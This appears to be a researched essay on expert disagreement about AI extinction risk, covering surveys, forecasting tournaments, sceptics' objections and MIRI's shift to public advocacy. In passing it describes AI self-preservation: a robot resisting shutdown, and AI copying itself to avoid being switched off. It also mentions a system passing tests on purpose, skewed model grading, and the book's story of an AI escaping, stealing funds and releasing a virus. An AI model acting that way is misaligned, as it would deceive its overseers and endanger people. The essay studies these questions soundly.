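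Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way the extinction question frames the subject. The question's three versions produced nearly the same average, which suggests that small changes of wording have little effect, but all three introduced the idea of catastrophe to people who might not have raised it themselves. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The results are compatible, since someone can give catastrophe a 10% chance and worry more often about something else. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals.

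Low response rates are a more serious problem. About 15% of the researchers invited to take the 2023 survey answered it, and a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened it. The organisers found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but that doesn't show whether worried and unworried researchers within each group were equally likely to respond.

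In 2024 the response rate was 10%. If half of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more, but only a fifth of those who didn't answer would have, the share among everyone invited is about 23%. The fall in the response rate may also have changed the mix of respondents between the two rounds. The survey could also underestimate the share, because the leading companies publish less than they used to and their researchers are probably underrepresented.

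In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers in the latest survey put the risk at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that an outsider has no consensus to defer to. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response. Researchers also disagree about the response. 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if development were faster, 34% if it were slower and 29% if it continued at the current pace. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

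### Sceptics who know the argument

An expert who rejects the argument may have misunderstood it, as some of Field's participants probably had. One participant, when asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, named the idea that AGI will develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. Carlsmith's and MIRI's arguments do not require a machine that is conscious or hates people, so rejecting this idea is not a reason to reject theirs.

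Another participant read a passage that forecast AI progress by extrapolating from past improvements, and replied that the same method, applied to computer chips, would eventually predict transistors smaller than the shortest physically meaningful length. This objection doesn't show where AI progress will stop, but it addresses the passage's reasoning, and the participant could not have made it without understanding the forecast.

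In 2015, Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep learning project, compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem was too distant for useful work. Russell replied that people actually preparing to move to Mars would be wise to think about what they would breathe there. Ng's timing argument has since weakened, because AI companies now openly try to build the systems he considered distant, and the median researcher expects them much sooner.

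By 2023 Ng was relying on a different objection. After talking to people who feared extinction, including Hinton, he said he could not see how AI would cause it. He thought AI would do more to protect humanity from pandemics and other threats than to endanger it. That December he described testing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by giving it a pretend command that would start a nuclear war. He told it to reduce carbon emissions and reminded it that humans cause most of them. GPT-4 never used the command, however he phrased the request.

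This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not take an instruction as literally as the machines in some old thought experiments. It is much weaker evidence about a system that could recognise a test and pass it on purpose, so it does not answer Bostrom's warning. Ng may have understood the warning and thought it too speculative to need an answer.

It is harder to argue that LeCun misunderstood the arguments. In a public exchange in 2019, Russell explained instrumental convergence to him using the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun replied that the reason disappears once the coffee has arrived. He added that engineers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, that they could add new limits when they saw bad behaviour,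 and that other machines could defend people against one that went wrong.

LeCun's replies are about whether engineers can control the tendency Russell described. He also doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level AI, and has proposed a different design in which a machine checks its possible actions against goals and safety limits written in by its makers. If he is right about future designs, MIRI's point about the difficulty of training a chosen goal into a network applies to them much less directly. If he is wrong, his safeguards depend on engineers being able to train in a chosen goal, which they can't yet do. Reading more of MIRI's work would not settle whether he is right, because nobody has built the machines in question.

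Recent sceptical papers also question specific steps in the argument. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* accepts that some programs can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at further changes, but denies that this alone demonstrates a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) addresses the last step, pointing out that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. A catastrophe could kill billions and leave survivors, so an argument for extinction has to explain what would kill them too. The paper accepts that extinction could also happen without a prior collapse. Its objection applies less to the broader claim that humanity might permanently lose control of its future, which doesn't require everyone to die.

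The claim that sceptical researchers have not understood the argument therefore describes some of them fairly but the best-known ones poorly. It also does little to explain a disagreement within the profession. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Both groups had the technical knowledge to follow the argument. Company researchers may have seen evidence that academics had not, or people who already expected explosive growth may have been more likely to take jobs at the companies.

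## 2022 to 2026: whether careful reasoners agreed after hearing the arguments

If intelligence and sound reasoning are enough to judge the argument for AI existential risk, able people who study it together should move closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run two studies that come close to testing this. Both brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

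### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The specialists included published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank staff who study existential risk in general. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Most of the discussion took place in writing. One participant remembered a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, whose feedback often took more than a week to arrive.

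Because nobody could be rewarded after human extinction for having predicted it, FRI paid for persuasive arguments, for correct forecasts of lesser events that might come first, and for correct predictions of what other participants would say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested the last method in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions whose answers could be checked, and found that people who tried to predict other forecasters' predictions were as accurate as people who tried to predict the events themselves. But if everybody in a group shares a mistaken assumption, the best guess about the group's forecasts will contain the same mistake.

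The two groups ended the tournament far apart on AI:

| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

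Some readers thought the superforecasters had never really taken in the argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that a couple of months of discussion, with a dozen other questions to answer, was probably too little time for even a smart person to absorb it. He quoted Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions. Many superforecasters he met took recent progress in AI for hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with somebody who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had formalised causal reasoning mathematically, but suspected there were similar doubts that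 the person never got round to mentioning.

### Eighty hours with the other side

FRI designed its next study partly to answer this complaint. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week discussion devoted to AI risk, held in April and May 2023 between eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. FRI found many of them through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

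The sceptics began by reading a long series of essays by Karnofsky, who had by then come to regard AI as a grave danger. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median time spent was 80 hours for sceptics and 31 hours for concerned participants.

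This time the question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the human population below a million or the world economy at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

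After the debate, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate of the risk than the least worried member of the concerned group. Estimates had changed only slightly, and little of that change was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

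Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well. At the end, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everybody would be very hard, and sceptics knew that the concerned group expected companies to cut corners under competition. However, FRI itself judged how well the lists matched, and a commenter on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out one of that side's arguments, that human survival would require many things to go right.

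### How two people can follow every step and end far apart

That omission matters because the sceptics made the same argument in reverse, saying that many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. Suppose two readers, Ana and Ben, agree that a catastrophe requires five steps. Each estimates the chance of every step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The numbers are invented.

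| Step | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than people exists by 2100 | 90% | 80% |
| Its makers have it pursue long-range goals | 80% | 60% |
| Its goals are not the intended ones | 70% | 45% |
| It tries to take power | 70% | 45% |
| It succeeds, and humanity never recovers | 60% | 30% |
| All five | 21% | 2.9% |

Ana's answer is about seven times Ben's, although they never differ by more than 30 percentage points on a single step. Neither has made a mistake in logic or misread a premise. In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', so disagreements of this size on individual steps could account for the whole gap.

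They can't account for the gap in the later study, where the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so very little of the difference comes from the first step. If the other four steps contributed equally, the concerned participant would have to give each about 69% and the sceptic about 19%. The sceptics evidently thought at least one step was very unlikely.

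Part of the explanation is that killing everyone would be hard. FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1%, roughly eight times that group's figure for an existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant said 32%. The gap is still very large when the question allows for survivors, but it shrinks from a factor of 170 to a factor of 32.

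Multiplying probabilities also lowers the estimate for whichever outcome a person thinks requires several steps. If survival requires five things to go right, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, humanity has only a 59% chance of surviving. A sceptic who thinks extinction requires a long chain of events and a worried person who thinks survival does can both multiply correctly. They disagree about what happens if nobody does anything special, and arithmetic can't settle that.

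### What would have changed their minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the risk. FRI wanted questions that would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if testers found this, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without it.

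For the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or about 5%. Progress on many AI abilities, and AI's economic effects over the next few years, mattered even less. The two groups' best cruxes also mostly differed, with the concerned participants' tending to be about alignment research and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. An advance in alignment theory might therefore reassure the concerned participants without changing the sceptics' views.

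Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect peers whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for a good reason. That is a form of deference, and even participants who could recite the other side's case relied on it. Alexander also deferred when he lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25% after seeing the tournament's results, although he was unimpressed by the objections McCluskey reported.

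The groups were closer on what might happen after 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. Several sceptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

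### Why they stayed apart

FRI traces much of the disagreement to starting assumptions that have little to do with computers. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both observations are accurate, but the groups disagree about which one applies to advanced AI.

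The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system. One commenter on FRI's summary thought the concerned side had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the past pattern won't continue. Another accepted this but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument doesn't persuade smart people with a good record of prediction, the commenter wrote, that is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

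This is probably the best case for deferring to the superforecasters, but they earned their record mostly on political questions that had answers within two years. It would help to know whether the concerned participants trust arguments with many steps on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold.

The choice of participants limits what either study can show. FRI picked the 22 people in the later study because they disagreed, and people with firm opinions are a poor guide to how an undecided newcomer would react to the same 80 hours. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts may have been worried before they studied the question. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with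 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months of evenings debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. FRI's staff had the impression that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and wondered whether they were more conscientious.

Prize money could do little to make people forecast carefully about 2100. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 3% would get a Brier score of 0.0009 and one who said 0.38% would get about 0.00001, and no realistic prize would make that difference worth an extra evening's reading. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already think, a tendency called myside bias, when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about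 the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants would be.

That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits someone who sincerely believes the danger will come later and has mostly talked to people who agree. The explanation applies equally to the sceptics, who could say 0.1% with just as little fear of being proved wrong.

The way people express tiny probabilities may also affect their estimates. In a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament, people who expressed the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An FRI employee thought that superforecasters and specialists would be much less affected, but had no test of this to cite. The difference between 0.38% and 3% could partly reflect differences in how comfortable people are with numbers below 1%.

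### The forecasts that have come due

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems achieved.

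| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the olympiad in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

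Each of these four results was two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying those ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour would be a serious error, because rapid improvement in the same kind of AI system produced all four results. They are much closer to one surprise than to four. Still, McCluskey was right that many of the people he argued with had mistaken real progress for hype.

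Over all the questions whose answers were known, though, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields, partly because the experts had been even more optimistic about some green technologies. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

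FRI also checked whether participants who forecast well in the short run were more or less worried about the long run. The correlation was close to zero for every risk. Asking the best forecasters has therefore not settled the argument about extinction so far, and citing the superforecasters' 0.38% as the verdict of the best judges does not settle it either.

Since the summer of 2025, FRI has surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*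 (2026), FRI acknowledged that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as experts and superforecasters had both done in 2022.

Superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In 2022, superforecasters had given AGI by 2030 a 1% chance and experts had given it 9%, though the question and panel were different.

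Forecasters who assume that AGI will arrive early may still disagree about the risk of extinction. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, FRI asked the superforecasters to estimate the risk again, assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of what the AI experts had estimated without that assumption.

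## 2022 to 2025: why MIRI turned from researchers to the public

MIRI began to give up on its own research before it turned to the public. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran it, wrote that the research programme it had started in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI later concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly" to prevent disaster. Until then it had mostly addressed people who might do useful technical work, but it had much less reason to prefer that audience if such work was not going to succeed in time.

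For two years MIRI had no strategy to replace its old one. In September 2021 Yudkowsky still called AI risk a technical problem, because he thought countries would never cooperate well enough to solve it any other way. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He advised people who hoped to solve the problem through policy to first try to ban gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. They would either gain experience by succeeding or learn how hard it was while they still had time. He doubted governments' competence, so his objection would have held even if every voter had understood the argument.

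### Spring 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) then called on AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they refused. Kahn (2023) reported the first signatures on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation, so people could sign it without accepting the argument about extinction.

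Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, as he explained in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough–We Need to Shut It All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which TIME magazine published the same day. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should track every specialised chip sold and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

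He also explained that he was now hopeful enough to say this in a magazine because of how people outside the AI industry reacted when they first heard about the risk of extinction. Friends had told him that these people tended to answer "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He found this saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. It contained no specific demands. The Center wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts worried about them. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as executives from Microsoft and Google, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

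### Why outsiders might have been more willing to stop

The day after the TIME article appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Yudkowsky why he had proposed something that governments were so unlikely to do. Yudkowsky said he had always assumed the idea had no popular support, but that he might have been wrong. He had heard that normal people were more willing to consider stopping than the people he had been talking to. This surprised Patel, who would have expected Silicon Valley's eccentrics to get the message first. Yudkowsky hesitantly suggested that the resistance might be "a midwit thing", using internet slang for a person of middling intelligence who is clever enough to talk himself out of something that both simpler and wiser people can see.

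That would partly reverse the narrow-audience view, but nobody had measured it, and the people Yudkowsky had been arguing with included some of the most capable engineers in the world. Calling them middling because they disagreed with him repeats a mistake that some of SIAI's supporters had made in 2010.

A simpler explanation is that outsiders have less to lose if AI development stops. An engineer who accepts the argument may have to give up a career, while a nurse gives up a product she has never seen. In a *Book Review* on his blog, Scott Alexander suggests that people dismiss claims that would change everything when the change would be inconvenient, and he admits to doing this himself about falling sperm counts. If he is right, the nurse doesn't reason better than the engineer, and she might resist just as stubbornly if somebody told her that hospitals do more harm than good.

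The two groups may also have been answering different questions, with people in the industry debating whether Yudkowsky's reasoning was correct and outsiders considering what to do if it might be. In a comment on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a forum post with long extracts from the TIME article, one reader reported sending the article to four clever friends who did not work on AI. One friend struggled with the central claim, finding it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured slowing down drastically because experts took the possibility seriously. Another thought it obvious that something so powerful, so poorly understood and so fast-moving was dangerous, but found the article overwrought and noticed missing steps in the argument. Four friends of one person are very weak evidence of how outsiders in general reasoned.

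People may also need less conviction to want a halt than critics of outsiders suppose. A LessWrong commenter illustrated this with air travel. Suppose a safe flight is worth 10 points and a fatal one minus 1,000. If 1% of flights crash, the expected gain is 9.9 points and the expected loss is 10, so flying is narrowly not worth it. With the same numbers for AGI, people should oppose building it unless they put the chance of extinction below about 1%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament would then favour building AGI, while the AI experts' 3% would count against it. The points are arbitrary, and the calculation ignores the chance that somebody else builds AGI anyway. But it shows that a listener who doubts most of the argument can still have a good reason to want a halt.

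Finally, Yudkowsky was comparing reactions from different years. Most of his arguments with the industry took place before ChatGPT, when highly capable machines still seemed remote, whereas the outsiders had just seen a machine write essays. Some leading researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, also spoke up in 2023. The outsiders were reacting for the first time and hadn't had time to think of objections, while many of the researchers had been repeating theirs for years. Yudkowsky knew of the outsiders' reactions only from his friends' reports. Pollsters and experimenters have since tested larger samples.

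### The plan of 2024

MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It said that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected, and that the TIME article had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, had attended a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

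That May, MIRI published a communications strategy under the heading "Shut it Down". It aimed to convince the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI feared that the usual bargaining among legislators would leave any law too weak to work. It believed they would pass a strong enough law only if they really understood that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children. As a fallback, MIRI asked governments to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later if they decided to.

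The strategy names several audiences:

| Audience | Why MIRI wants to reach them | What it expects of them |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers and their staff | They can pass the laws | Some can't check the claims or reason deeply about them |
| Policy advisers | Policymakers turn to them | Those who think carefully about risk, especially in national security, may be persuadable |
| General public | Elected politicians want to please voters | The more people call for regulation, the likelier it becomes |
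| Very technical readers | They can put MIRI's reasoning to the test | Once persuaded, they are the hardest to sway back and the likeliest to convince others |

MIRI did not expect to convince a large majority of the people officials would recognise as AI experts, and did not think it needed to. It hoped to find advisers with a particular skill at reasoning. This hope is similar to the 2010 comment about the "top 5%", except that MIRI now looked for such people near governments.

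Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It refused, saying that many other organisations already took the moderate approach and that their staff often agreed with MIRI in private. It also argued that audiences can tell when somebody is manipulating them, and that only the whole message could justify so large a demand. MIRI accepted that some people would discount its views or stop inviting it in the short term.

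The first reason depends on how a blunt group affects moderate ones. One commenter on the TIME article thought the little evidence there was suggested that extreme demands make a cause more visible and win support for its moderate wing. Another worried that if nothing terrible happened for a few years, people would decide the alarmists had overreacted and would be harder to warn next time.

### What MIRI gave up and what it kept

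MIRI dropped the claim that few people can understand the argument, but only for a short version of it. It planned to write most of its material for policymakers, advisers and the public at the level of an introductory course. By the end of 2024 it described its case as much simpler and less technical than before. It argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will probably cause a catastrophe if we build it before we are ready, that we are nowhere near ready, and that we should therefore not build it. The change of goal made this simpler case possible, because a voter only needs to believe that nobody has solved alignment yet to support a halt.

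MIRI still relied on a narrow audience to check the argument. It said that only technical readers could hold it to a high standard.

MIRI almost reversed its old ranking of which audiences it could persuade. It now had more hope of moving voters and security officials than of winning over most AI experts. It also stopped treating public attention as harmful. In 1999 Yudkowsky had feared that an alarmed public would lead politicians to interfere with AI development, but by 2024 MIRI wanted them to interfere. It asked supporters who had discussed the danger only with other insiders to start talking about it with friends and family.

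MIRI was least enthusiastic about its change of mind on leverage. In its January update, it wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. When a LessWrong reader later traced how MIRI had come to favour policy work, Yudkowsky replied that he was still no great optimist about it, but "There is just nothing else left." MIRI had come to think better of the public, but it turned to them mainly because it had lost hope in research.

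Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the January update, writing that the organization was better suited to research than to publicity. She thought the debate most lacked technical evidence for government science advisers, regulators and AI company leaders. She expected to achieve more by influencing those companies over the next one to three years than by hoping for substantial regulation. A reader of the update criticized its pessimism instead, arguing that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, too few to show that the problem is out of reach.

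Another reader warned that if MIRI told the world alignment was very hard and researchers then seemed to make progress, MIRI would lose the credibility to say anything else about AI. The answer was that if alignment really turned out to be easier than MIRI thought, people ought to trust MIRI less. This answer is an improvement on 2010, because it names a result that would count against MIRI. But most of the public couldn't tell real progress from apparent progress, so they would have to rely on experts again.

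The habit of telling newcomers to read first also persisted. Under LessWrong's copy of the TIME article, the moderators asked anyone who wanted to question the basics of AI risk to do so in a separate thread. One member feared that other members would assume people who disagreed with Yudkowsky had not read the Sequences.

### A year of false starts

MIRI found it hard to write for a new audience. Its communications team had two people at the start of 2024 and hired three more by the end of April. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the team spent much of the year disagreeing about its audience. The senior staff knew the many ways clever people close to the subject misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences who might struggle with technical material. Each side often doubted that the other's approach would work.

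By spring the team's manager, Gretta Duleba, had decided that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. She interviewed people who knew varying amounts about AI risk, and a colleague tried out services that test messages quickly. Howe reports some success and several new hypotheses, but no results. The team missed its 2024 launch dates for a new website, mainly because it could not get the text right. Some members were disappointed by how little they had published.

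MIRI's hiring policy that year was based on the view that explaining AI risk to a competent, careful writer was easier than teaching great writing to someone who already agreed. If that was right, great writing was rarer than the ability to follow the argument, at least among applicants.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The most ambitious product of the new strategy was Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. They argue that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, tell a story of how it might happen and propose a plan to prevent it. At 256 pages, the book was short enough for readers of the Sequences to give to a friend.

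Yudkowsky and Soares replace many technical steps with parables. To show that intelligence can matter more than physical strength, they imagine a contest among gods who sponsor different species. When the ape-god says it is about to win, the others point out that its creatures have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god can't see which part of an ape's body is supposed to produce rocket fuel. The parable shows well how observers can miss a form of power that does not exist yet. But every reader knows that humans reached the moon, so the doubting gods look foolish from the start, and the story can't show that AI is now where the apes were then.

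The parables about goals are about Mink, an imaginary chatbot that a company has trained to keep its users engaged. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, cages humans and makes them chat with it forever. In the next, it prefers artificial partners, so it kills the humans and builds better ones. In a third, it finds that certain meaningless strings of text satisfy it more than any conversation, much as a drug can satisfy people more than what they evolved to enjoy. In the last, it ends up preferring angry partners, for reasons nobody could have predicted. Each version moves further from what the company intended. Readers can see without mathematics why training for one thing might produce a taste for another, but they would need evidence about real networks to know how often this happens.

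MIRI had planned from the start to put that kind of detail elsewhere. Its 2024 strategy proposed a short book for general readers and an online reference for the complexities the book would have to leave out. The book's website now has a long supplement and an annotated draft treaty. This division is sensible, but people who read only the book get the conclusion at full confidence without all the support for it. The book even states its conclusion in its title, against the advice in Yudkowsky's own essay on inferential distance.

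### Sales and reviews

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list dated 5 October. The ranking doesn't show how many buyers were new to the subject. Supporters had campaigned for early orders, and in *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (peterbarnett, 2025), a MIRI employee urged members of the effective altruism movement to buy the book before publication. MIRI (2025) says the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. That winter, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It brought in just over $1.8 million and secured a matching grant.

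Critics who took the danger seriously disagreed about whether the simplification worked. Alexander said he would comfortably recommend the book to ordinary people, but he disliked its takeover story, in which an AI called Sable becomes much more capable through a fictional technique that lets it think with far more chips at once. It then escapes, steals cryptocurrency and releases a virus that gives people cancer. Alexander thought that each twist gave readers another chance to find the whole thing crazy, and that a dull story in which companies hand more and more work to AI would have been more convincing. He also wondered whether the book spent most of its effort on the step that people doubt.

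Transformer, a publication about AI policy, ran a *Book Review* that said *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should have been a wake-up call but was "such a chore to read". The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "highly readable" in an endorsement. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expressed disappointment that the book lacked a detailed account of how modern AI works and why experts worry about it. MIRI had decided that general readers could do without this material.

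Other critics followed the argument but rejected a particular step. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, by an AI safety researcher, argues against the book that humanity has good chances to reduce the risk before superintelligence arrives, and that most effort should go into using them. Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, calls the book accessible but objects to its remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier reports that more mainstream safety organisations consider such policies impossible to carry out, and ruinous to the world economy if they were. She also thinks some people in the field welcomed the book merely because it drew attention to the risk.

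The *Book Review* in the newsletter Changing Lanes objects that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer republished it, he added some evidence against his own view, from a test in which Anthropic asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when they learned that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when a good grade would. That may be a sign that the models wanted to protect the author, though it could also reflect training to avoid harm. Either way, the reviewer could say which premise he doubted and what might change his mind.

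Newspapers and magazines gave general readers conflicting advice. Jacob Aron of New Scientist called the arguments "superficially appealing but fatally flawed", as quoted in *Will Yudkowsky and Soares' book get on the NYT bestseller list*. In his Guardian piece, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. But he added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, and that everyone has a strong motive to disbelieve this prediction.

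MIRI said it was too early to judge the book's effect but that it saw promising signs. Interviews with the two men had drawn millions of views, several members of Congress had said that the book influenced them, and strangers seemed more aware of the issue. MIRI also noticed that people were more receptive when they heard about the danger from sources they already trusted, and the book's endorsers ranged from the actress Whoopi Goldberg to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. MIRI reported all this in an appeal for donations, and the progress of AI could also have raised awareness. Members of LessWrong wondered how outsiders were responding. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* offered them one reader's response, but that reader had known of LessWrong for years and had picked up the book because of Alexander's review.

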